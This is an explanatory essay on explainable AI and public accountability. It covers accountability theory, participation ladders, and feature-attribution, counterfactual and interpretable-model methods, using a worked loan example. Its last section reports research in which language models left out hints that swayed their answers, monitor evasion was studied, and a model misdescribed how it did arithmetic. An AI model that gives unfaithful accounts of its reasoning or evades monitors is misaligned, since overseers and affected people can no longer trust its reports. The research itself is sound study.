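# Explainable AI and public oversight of AI systems: methods, evidence and limits

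## Accountability, explanation and participation: the basic ideas

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods for explaining why an AI system produced an output. Participatory oversight gives the public a say in whether and how an institution uses such a system, through arrangements such as citizens' juries and civilian review boards. Interest in both grew as public authorities took up machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions. Governments now use those predictions in decisions about welfare benefits, immigration, tax, policing and child protection. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk cites a 2020 survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning. Machine-learning models can contain millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can follow the calculation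 by reading them.

One of Pamuk's cases is "Catch and Revoke", a policy that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in March 2025. Under the policy, the government would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups, and would revoke the visas of students whose posts fit that description. The press reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence and did not explain what part the tool played in the decisions. It could have offered an explanation by publishing the phrases that the tool weighs most heavily, but it is much less clear that this would have made anyone answerable.

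### Accountability as a relation

Researchers on algorithmic systems most often borrow their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. His article on the institutions of the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

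Giving an account usually has three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, providing data on tasks, procedures or outcomes and, especially after a failure, explanations and justifications. Second, the forum debates the account with the actor, questioning whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum judges the conduct. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or a veto on the decision, or informal, such as bad publicity that damages a career.

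Scholars disagree about whether consequences belong in the definition of accountability, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. This requirement is fairly easy to meet. In many countries an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, cannot punish anyone but can still be very effective in securing redress. Parliament may apply the pressure that the ombudsman cannot.

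On this definition, transparency is not accountability, because publishing a document may give a forum material to work with but does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Participation is not accountability either, because citizens who comment on a proposal contribute to a decision, whereas a forum examines conduct afterwards. Bovens admits that this second distinction can be hard to draw, since officials who expect a hostile hearing adjust their plans beforehand. With AI it is harder still. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) draws on a systematic review by Wieringa, who concluded that accountability has to be established separately for each phase of a system's life. A hearing held just before a city switches a model on, for example, takes place before deployment but after the training data has been chosen.

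Outsiders also have trouble identifying the actor, because so many people handle a policy that nobody outside can tell who contributed what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. With an AI system, a vendor, a data team and a procurement office are also involved. One way round the problem is to hold the whole organisation to account, so that the forum doesn't have to identify the individuals responsible. Good records also help. *Accountability Capture* (2025) applies Bovens's model to record-keeping and counts any record that helps someone give an account to a forum as potential support for accountability.

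An XAI method therefore supplies only part of the first stage. It provides information about a calculation, but a forum has to judge conduct, such as buying the model, choosing its data or letting its score count in a decision. Someone has to add an account of that conduct and address it to a forum entitled to ask for it. Institutions have to provide the questioning, judgement and consequences.

### Explaining an output, explaining a model, justifying its use

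People who ask why a system did something may want different kinds of explanation. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global ones, which concern the model as a whole. For a visa tool of the kind Pamuk describes, a local explanation might be that two posts containing a certain phrase pushed one student's score over the threshold. A global explanation would show which phrases raise scores across all accounts, and by how much.

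Neither would give a reason for revoking a visa on such evidence. That takes a justification, an argument that the decision was right by some moral, legal or political standard, and McDermid and colleagues hold that XAI methods do not provide one. If a method shows that the model gives a feature a large weight, that is because the feature helped the model make accurate predictions during training. The reason it should count has to come from the people who selected the data and decided which errors to tolerate. The developers of a self-driving car, for instance, may accept many false alarms so that the car misses fewer real pedestrians. Only the developers can defend that choice, which is built into the model.

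Pamuk makes a finer division, into five things that an authority might have to justify:

- the result in an individual case;
- the rule that the algorithm applies;
- the choice of what the system optimises;
- the way the developers trained it, and how well it performs;
- its effects on society, including who gains and who loses.

The main explanation techniques deal with the first two. Pamuk would focus on the other three, because they involve choices by officials that citizens can understand and dispute without following the mathematics. A child protection model might rate a family as high risk partly because of the parents' postcode or shopping habits. Disclosing this explains the score but gives the parents no sense that the decision was appropriate.

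The legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr, whom Pamuk cites, argue that US administrative law does not require an intuitive link between an algorithm's inputs and the decision. Pamuk grants that they may be right about existing law but argues that legality is too low a standard if citizens are to judge the systems that govern them. The dispute is over what the explanation is for. An agency defending one decision in court may need little more than a consistent rule, while voters deciding whether the agency should have the system need to know its purpose, error rates and effects.

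### Human-centred design and the person who is not the user

Designers have their own method for fitting technology to people. Human-centred design is a repeated cycle of studying users and their setting, stating what they need, designing, and testing the design with them. The reference text is ISO 9241-210, part of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization confirmed as current in 2025. The identical text in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) prescribes four linked activities:

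1. Understanding and specifying the context of use. The team identifies the users and other stakeholder groups, their goals and tasks, and the technical, physical and social environment.
2. Specifying the user requirements, in terms that the team can later test. One example in the text is that 90 percent of intended users should succeed in diverting an incoming call to voicemail.
3. Producing design solutions, from paper sketches to working prototypes.
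4. Evaluating the design from the user's perspective. In a test with users, people carry out tasks on the prototype instead of watching a demonstration. Where such tests are impractical, experts can inspect the design or simulate its use.

The team repeats the cycle as it learns more, and may start at any point. For example, if users are complaining about an existing system, the team can start with evaluation.

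Two features of this procedure matter when the client is a government. First, the four activities begin only after someone has decided that the system is needed, so the question of whether a welfare office should score its claimants for fraud risk at all comes before the cycle. Second, the procedure defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, including people who work with its output, such as the caseworker in the welfare office. The claimant is an affected person, someone the office uses the output to make decisions about, whether or not they ever use the system themselves.

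The standard uses "human-centred" instead of "user-centred" to include such people among the stakeholders a design affects. Under it, designers should take account of anyone the system can affect, directly or indirectly. But its principle on involvement and its guidance on testing refer to users. A team could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and test every screen with caseworkers without ever speaking to a claimant.

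McDermid and colleagues use the term "prediction-recipients" for affected people who are not users, such as mortgage applicants, hospital patients and offenders in custody. Many of them cannot opt out. The standard's case for human-centred design is partly commercial, since well-designed products sell and users may reject a bad one, but a benefits claimant who dislikes the fraud model cannot switch to another welfare office. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) names informedness, consent and agency as the conditions of meaningful participation and argues that secondary stakeholders, as well as primary ones, are owed them, though real consent is hard to give when refusing means losing the benefit.

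Sigfrids, Leikas and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centricity in AI governance*, argue that policy documents applied human-centred design to government without adapting it. They say that treating citizens as users hides the wider effects of AI on work, democracy and the distribution of power, as well as the part citizens could play in collective decisions. Their argument is about policy language and is not based on tests of particular systems. It fits the conclusions that Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) draw from research on public services in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*. They find that most work on AI explanation is too technical for lay people, limited to the inside of the model, and disconnected from any possibility of changing the outcome. They consider transparency meaningful only when people can act on what they learn.

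### Participation and power

Activities called participation vary enormously in how much they let people do. The classic scale comes from Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. She defined participation as a redistribution of power to people who lacked it. Her ladder has eight rungs, listed here from the top down.

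| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Govern a programme or institution themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Outvote officials on a particular plan, or veto it |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate with officials under rules that neither side can change alone |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
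| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Answer surveys and speak at meetings and hearings |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Receive information, usually with no channel for a reply |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Attend sessions meant to correct their own supposed failings |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Lend their names to plans that officials have already made |

Consultation causes more confusion than any other rung because it sometimes works. In Denver, planners thought that residents who shopped at overpriced local stores needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that those stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to create credit institutions instead. In New Haven, officials who had drafted a grant proposal without the residents called 300 of them to a meeting, asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic, and described this as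 participation in planning. Officials in both cities heard from residents but differed in their willingness to listen, and consultation gives citizens no control over that willingness.

Philadelphia's residents gained such a hold. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners. The city's planning agency had to settle its differences with them before sending a plan to the city council, which kept the final say. Arnstein counted about fifteen of the programme's first seventy-five cities as sharing power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the change.

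Arnstein called the ladder a simplification, since citizens and officials are both divided among themselves and real programmes might need 150 rungs. It also leaves out obstacles such as racism among the powerful and a lack of organisation or expertise among the poor. High rungs create a further difficulty because residents who can block a plan become actors in Bovens's sense, and the neighbours they speak for may want an account from them.

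Researchers now apply the ladder to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) reports that in ordinary practice users get no higher than informing or consultation. In *The urban right to AI*, a thesis based on work with Montreal residents, Mushkani (2026) finds that many self-described participatory projects are on the same middle rungs. The thesis judges participation by who has the power to decide, regardless of how many people attend.

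For law and policy, a simpler division between consultative and binding participation is often enough. Participation is consultative when people give their views and the institution remains free to ignore them. It is binding when the law requires the institution to complete the process, or obey its result, before acting. For example, under the surveillance ordinance in Oakland, California, city departments need the council's approval, after review by a citizens' commission, before they may use a surveillance technology. Among binding rules, a duty to hold a hearing can delay a system and make facts public, but only a duty to obtain approval allows someone to stop it.

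For any method of explanation or participation, we can ask who learns what, who can respond, and who must act on the response.

A description of an AI explanation should specify who receives it and what they learn. A claimant learns nothing from a chart of feature weights on a caseworker's screen, for example, and even a claimant who learns why one score was high still knows nothing about the model's error rate or the reasons for buying it.

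People may respond to an AI system by appealing against one decision or by challenging the whole system. The right to do so is of little use to someone who lacks the time, evidence or expert help to exercise it. Others, such as a regulator or an elected council, may also respond on people's behalf.

Saying who must act on the response requires identifying a person or body with the power to change the decision or withdraw the system. It also requires identifying what compels them to use that power, whether a court order, a statutory vote or the prospect of losing office.

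## How explanations of a decision are produced and what they leave out

Most explainable AI methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces an account of a model's outputs after developers have trained it. An interpretable model needs no such procedure, because a person can follow its calculation. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, find that most surveys of the field focus on explaining predictions and neglect the data, the set-up of the analysis and the quality of the model. An invented loan refusal, small enough to work out by hand, shows how the main methods differ and where those omissions matter.

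A bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 1, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. One applicant has a low income and a missed payment on her credit record. The bank compares her with a reference applicant who has a higher income and a clean record but is otherwise identical.

| Income | Missed payment on record | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (reference applicant) | No | 0.8 | Approved |
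| Low | No | 0.5 | Approved |
| Higher | Yes | 0.6 | Approved |
| Low (the applicant) | Yes | 0.2 | Refused |

A low income alone lowers the score by 0.3, and a missed payment alone lowers it by 0.2. Together they lower it by 0.6, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate effects. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction. A real credit model may use dozens of features, and nobody could read a table of all their combinations.

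### Feature attribution: LIME and SHAP

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit, or the blame, for an output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a widely used version called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It needs a case to explain and the ability to run the model, but no access to the model's internals. It has four steps:

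1. Describe the case in components that a person can understand, such as the words in a document or the patches of an image.
2. Make many variants by removing components at random, and run the model on each.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original case.
4. Fit a simple linear formula to the model's outputs, with a limit on how many components it may use.

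In the last step the procedure looks for the formula $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the model's output for a variant $z$ and $\pi_x(z)$ is the variant's weight. The reader receives a short list of components, each with a positive or negative number.

In the loan case, "removing" a problem here means replacing the applicant's value with the reference applicant's. If the applicant's own case has a weight of 1, the cases with one change have 1/2, and the case with both changes has 1/4, the best-fitting formula gives −0.37 for low income and −0.27 for the missed payment. It predicts a score of 0.48 for the applicant without the missed payment, but the model's actual score is 0.5. Anyone relying on the formula would wrongly conclude that clearing the missed payment could not get her the loan.

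The error arises because a linear formula cannot represent the interaction. Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledged that no faithful linear explanation may exist where a model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits and showing the reader the result.

LIME has proved useful for finding faults in models. Ribeiro and his co-authors tested it on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. A developer could see this flaw in the data at once from the list of words, though the high accuracy had hidden it.

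Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to the features of a model. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, and $v(S)$ is the score when the features in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The bracket is the change in the score when feature $i$ also switches to the applicant's value. The fraction, which weights this change, is the proportion of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

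With two features there are only two orders. If income switches first, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.2 when the missed payment switches, a change of −0.3 for each feature. If the missed payment switches first, the score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then to 0.2, a change of −0.2 for the missed payment and −0.4 for income. Averaging over the two orders gives −0.35 for income and −0.25 for the missed payment. These shares add up to −0.6, the whole gap between the applicant and the reference.

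The reader usually receives a bar chart that leads from the reference score to the applicant's score, and it is easy to misread. Adding the missed payment's 0.25 back to the applicant's 0.2 gives 0.45, which suggests that clearing the missed payment would still leave her short of approval. Clearing it would actually raise her score to 0.5, and correcting her income instead would raise it to 0.6. Either change alone would bring approval. The chart understates these gains because the Shapley rule splits the interaction equally between the two features, while removing either problem removes the whole interaction.

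Lundberg and Lee justify the method with a uniqueness theorem. They require that the shares add up to the model's output, that a missing feature gets no share, and that a feature's share never falls when a change to the model makes the feature matter more. Only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual weights break at least one of them, so in the loan case its formula gives the applicant 0.21 instead of 0.2. But the theorem applies only once somebody has chosen how to represent missing features.

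Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with every feature added. With 20 features, there are more than a million. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style fit with one particular set of weights recovers the Shapley values, so analysts can estimate them from a sample of combinations.

### Counterfactual explanation

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the result to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search for one as an optimisation:

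$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The applicant's data is $x$, the altered data is $x'$, and $y'$ is the result she wanted. The first term penalises altered data that misses this result, and the distance $d$ penalises large alterations. The program solves the problem, raises $\lambda$ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and solves it again until the output is close enough to $y'$. Runs from different random starting points may give different answers, and the paper suggests offering the person several.

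A rejected loan applicant might be told "The bank would have approved your loan if your record had shown no missed payment" or "The bank would have approved your loan if your income had been higher". Both statements are true. The EU's Court of Justice has mentioned this kind of information as one way to explain an automated decision.

Which sentence comes first depends on how distance is measured. As a starting point, Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adding up the results. A £5,000 change in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. This measure also tends to favour changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. The method can fail for a yes-or-no feature, because whenever most applicants have the same value, the median absolute deviation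 is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. The designer must then decide how many pounds of income are equivalent to one missed payment.

In their own experiment, the choice of distance greatly changed the results. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction up to the average. One black student had a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search changed the student's race to white, the exam score to 28.9 and the grade average to an impossible 5.3. After rescaling, it changed race to white, the exam score to 33.4 and the grade average to 3.4.

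Both answers showed that the network relied on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have influenced a decision even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes two purposes for counterfactuals. One is recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time, and the other is contestation, which means challenging the decision already made. For recourse, a counterfactual has to concern something the person can change, and even then the advice may fail because features affect one another. For instance, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more also shortens her time with her current employer, which the model may count against her. For contestation, the most useful counterfactual often concerns something she cannot change, such as her race, so a single counterfactual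 will seldom serve both purposes.

### Explanation by similar cases

Example-based methods explain a decision with cases rather than numbers. In the simplest version, a program uses a measure of similarity to find the stored past cases that most closely match a loan applicant's data. The applicant might learn that the bank lent to three people with similar incomes and similar records of missed payments, and that two of them defaulted.

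Another kind of explanation identifies the training examples that most influenced a prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates how an output would change if the model had been trained without a particular example. The explanation lists the examples with the largest estimated effect, which can help a developer find one that was wrongly labelled.

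Unlike a list of feature weights, past cases can include outcomes. The two defaults are some evidence that the bank's caution is reasonable, but the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Choosing a similarity measure raises the same difficulty as choosing a distance measure for a counterfactual. If the measure gives income little weight, the applicant may see borrowers whose incomes were very different from hers.

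### The wrong record and the unexplained threshold

Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error. The model's calculation and the explanations stay the same. SHAP still gives −0.25 to a payment that the applicant never missed, which correctly describes the calculation. She may notice the mistake if the explanation mentions the payment, but she has no reason to suspect one if the bank sends her the counterfactual about income.

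Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has recorded her debts or income wrongly. A counterfactual about her debt-to-income ratio would alert her to the error, because she can work out the ratio herself, but she might be given a different counterfactual. They conclude that the bank should show applicants the data it holds and ask them to confirm it. This is cheaper than any XAI method and far more likely to find the error.

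Both kinds of explanation leave out the bank's reason for choosing a threshold of 0.5. Shapley shares describe the score, so they would be the same whether the bank approved loans at 0.1 or at 0.9. A counterfactual does depend on the threshold, because clearing the missed payment would no longer be enough if the bank raised the threshold to 0.55, but it doesn't include the reason for the choice. That reason would have to come from the bank, which decides how many reliable borrowers it will turn away to avoid one default. McDermid and colleagues made the same distinction between explaining an output and justifying its use.

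### When the explanation changes and the decision does not

The bank also chose to compare the applicant with someone who has a good income and a clean record. It could instead use someone with the same low income but no missed payment, who scores 0.5. Income then receives a share of 0 and the missed payment receives −0.3. If the reference is someone with a higher income and a missed payment, who scores 0.6, income receives −0.4 and the missed payment 0. All three reference applicants qualify for the loan, and the model is the same each time, but the explanation attributes the refusal mostly to income with the first, entirely to the missed payment with the second and entirely to income with the third.

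*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) attributes credit refusals by comparing refused applicants with reference applicants who passed, and acknowledges that the Shapley rule does not settle which references to use. A lender can average over several references, but it has to choose their weights. The method also groups related fields into blocks to keep the calculation exact. If the block on revolving credit receives a large share of the attribution, the applicant cannot tell from that share whether her balance was too high or her credit limit too low.

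Many SHAP tools replace the single reference with a background dataset, from which they draw values for the missing features. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing this dataset can change the explanation for the same person and model. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they replace a missing feature. Some use a fixed value such as zero or the average. Others draw values from the whole population, which can produce unlikely combinations of features, and others draw only from people who resemble the person in question.

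No version did best on every measure. A baseline of zeros did best on a test of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation reflects what determined the output. The test removes features in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain. A baseline of averages did poorly on stability and selectivity.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial, one treating a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and the other as a reason against it. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found that their explanations often conflicted, across different kinds of model. In 86 percent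 of responses to a further survey of 24 data scientists, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. A model's owner can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading.

Better software would not remove all of these problems. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to features add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear if a feature that acts independently gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

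Completeness requires the shares given to a model's inputs to add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. If the model uses only income, income's share must equal that whole difference, so it is negative for an applicant who scores below average. She cannot learn from this share whether earning slightly more would help, because that depends on how the score changes near her present income.

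The theorem extends the point to models with many features. For any two ways that a sufficiently flexible model might behave near a case, there are models that behave in each way and receive the same attribution. A test based on the attribution alone therefore cannot guarantee better results than random guessing:

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly finding it absent. The proof assumes features that take a range of values, so it would cover a neural network that used income in pounds but does not directly cover the four-row loan table.

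A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks on each and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended on the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to chance on images. The researchers advise defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. If the applicant wants to know whether £2,000 more income would help, the bank should enter the higher figure and look at the score.

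Retraining causes a separate problem when features overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning it ranks every feature. For example, income and debt-to-income ratio carry much of the same information, so one training run may produce a model that relies on income and another an equally good model that relies on the ratio. The ranking must then change between the models, misdescribe one of them or declare a tie.

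In one study's credit example, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 retrainings and the debt ratio first in the rest. The study found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 percent but produced ties between interchangeable features. Averaging is a sensible way to study which features matter in lending overall, but it is less helpful to a refused applicant because only one of those models decided her case.

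### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) finds that an unstable explanation is largely unable to help someone overturn a bad decision. The paper judges the bank by its own standards, under which a refusal is wrong if the applicant would have repaid. A refusal is also wrong, in a weaker sense, if her true probability of repaying, given her features, was above the bank's threshold.

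A counterfactual explanation might show a refused loan applicant that a nearly identical applicant who earns £100 more would be approved. If two people this similar should get the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But the mistake may be approving the higher earner, in which case the refusal was correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same. If LIME gives income a negative weight where a higher income ought to help, and the formula fits well enough, then the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near the applicant, though they may still be right for her. Most models have errors somewhere nearby, so finding one is weak evidence about any particular decision.

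These proofs generously assume that the person's intuition about what ought to happen is correct. That intuition may be wrong, since a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old differently from an almost identical 18-year-old. The theorems do not cover SHAP, although the authors expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods.

They identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself:

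- **Conflicting models.** The bank trains several models by the same process, all equally well supported by the data, and reports how many would have approved the applicant. If 14 out of 20 refuse her and 6 approve, a model drawn at random from that process has an estimated chance of at least 30 percent of being wrong about her.
- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that she never missed a payment, and the bank runs the model again. Her score is now 0.5. Unless the bank is prepared to doubt its own model, it must accept that the refusal was an error.
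- **Evidence the model never used.** The applicant might produce a signed contract for a better-paid job. On average, decisions that use more of the relevant evidence are wrong less often.

Corrected data gives her the strongest case. The conflict between models is harder to use, because the 30 percent figure would be the same if 14 models had approved her and 6 had refused. It shows that her case is uncertain, but not which side is right. New evidence often leads to negotiation, since none of the bank's models includes the job contract and somebody must judge how much it should count. All three leave the threshold unchallenged, which the authors treat as an ethical choice by the bank and do not analyze.

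They also set aside discrimination, where a counterfactual can do much more. If changing only the applicant's race would have brought approval, Huang and Grote argue that she has grounds to contest the refusal, even if race was not the main reason for it. She does not need proof, because in their account information supports contestation when it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. An error "somewhere nearby" might occasionally meet that standard, though it would not justify reversing the decision.

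The applicant still has to obtain the right counterfactual. A model might refuse a black woman and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but approve her if both were. Testing race and sex separately would miss the problem, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of protected characteristics. Huang and Grote would let people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with a caseworker to help choose them. They would limit the number of questions because unrestricted access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such limited access. Both proposals cost more than an automatic letter but give the applicant some control over which explanation she gets.

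### Interpretable models instead of explanations

The loan model in the example is simple enough for the bank to publish in full, so it needs no SHAP chart. The score starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.3 for a low income, 0.2 for a missed payment and a further 0.1 for both. With these rules, the applicant could check her own score and see both routes to approval. She could also see the extra deduction for having both problems, which the Shapley shares don't show, and ask the bank to justify it.

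An interpretable model takes the same inputs as any other, but during training its developers restrict the search to forms that people can follow, such as short lists of rules, small decision trees, points systems or comparisons with a few typical cases. The reader therefore sees the model's actual calculation. Lundberg and Lee themselves say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

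The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it does not know whether it is wrong in her case.

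Rudin also denies that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data consists of meaningful, well-organised features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 100 pieces of information. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, was about as accurate on data from Florida. A typing error among that many inputs to COMPAS can go unnoticed and affect someone's parole, whereas a prisoner can check all three rules of the simpler model.

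One reply to Rudin is that complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate than simpler ones, as Krishna and colleagues note. Rudin's claim is strongest for data in tables, such as a bank's records, and weaker for photographs or free text, where single pixels or words mean little on their own. Another reply is that a model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. Ribeiro and his co-authors observe that nobody can take in a linear model with hundreds of significant features, and some experiments suggest that supposedly interpretable models can make users worse at spotting mistakes.

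Another objection is that people can rely on a calculation without following it. Huang and Grote describe the view that a model's tested track record justifies trusting it, with experts checking the model on the public's behalf. This is a good answer to someone asking whether a model works in general, but it does little for an applicant whose record contains an error, because a model that is right 95 percent of the time can still be wrong about her.

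Because many models can fit the data equally well, Rudin argues that a simple one is probably among them and that developers should look for it. But if several simple models fit equally well, the choice between them may be arbitrary, and an applicant near the threshold may pass under one and fail under another. Publishing the chosen model lets people dispute its rules, but it does not show that the bank chose well.

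Rudin's argument is stronger for credit, benefits and similar decisions based on tables of data. An authority that wants to use a black box for such a decision should first show that the black box is more accurate than a good interpretable model on the same data, and by enough to justify what the affected person loses. An interpretable model makes it much easier to see how much the missed payment and the 0.5 threshold each matter, though it still will not reveal that the missed payment is an error or why the threshold was set at 0.5.

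### Language models' accounts of themselves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are far too complex to publish as a set of rules, but they can produce an explanation in plain English on request. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is called a chain of thought. If a bank used such a model to assess loans, an applicant might receive a clear paragraph giving the missed payment as the reason for refusal. But the model generates that paragraph too, and it may not reflect what determined the decision.

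Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer by changing the input. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

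These models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without written reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. A loan assessment with two or three decisive facts is probably not that hard, so the applicant should not accept the paragraph without a check. The bank could delete the missed payment and run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

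Researchers can also check a model's explanation against its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the answer while another computed its last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as taught in schools, instead of the method it had used.

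## Designing explanations with their users and testing whether they help

A bank could send the same SHAP chart to the engineer who maintains its loan model, the loan officer and the refused applicant, but probably only the engineer would get much use from it. The officer needs to know whether to overrule the model in this case, and the applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) therefore ask designers to decide, before picking a method, who needs the explanation, what that person needs explained, and how the explanation should reach them.

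### Who, what and how

Dhar and colleagues sort the people around an AI system into four groups by what they know and what they are trying to do.

| Group | Examples | Knowledge | Goal | Formats that tend to suit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers, researchers | Technical | Find faults and improve the model | Numbers, interactive tools |
| Operators | Doctors, bankers | Of the field, such as medicine | Use outputs in their decisions | Quick charts, interactive tools |
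| Validators | Auditors, compliance officers | Some of both | Check fairness, robustness and compliance | A mixture |
| Subjects | Patients, customers | Little of either | Understand or contest a decision about them | Plain text, counterfactuals |

Operators are what the ISO standard calls users, and subjects are affected people. One person can belong to two groups, as when an engineer audits a model.

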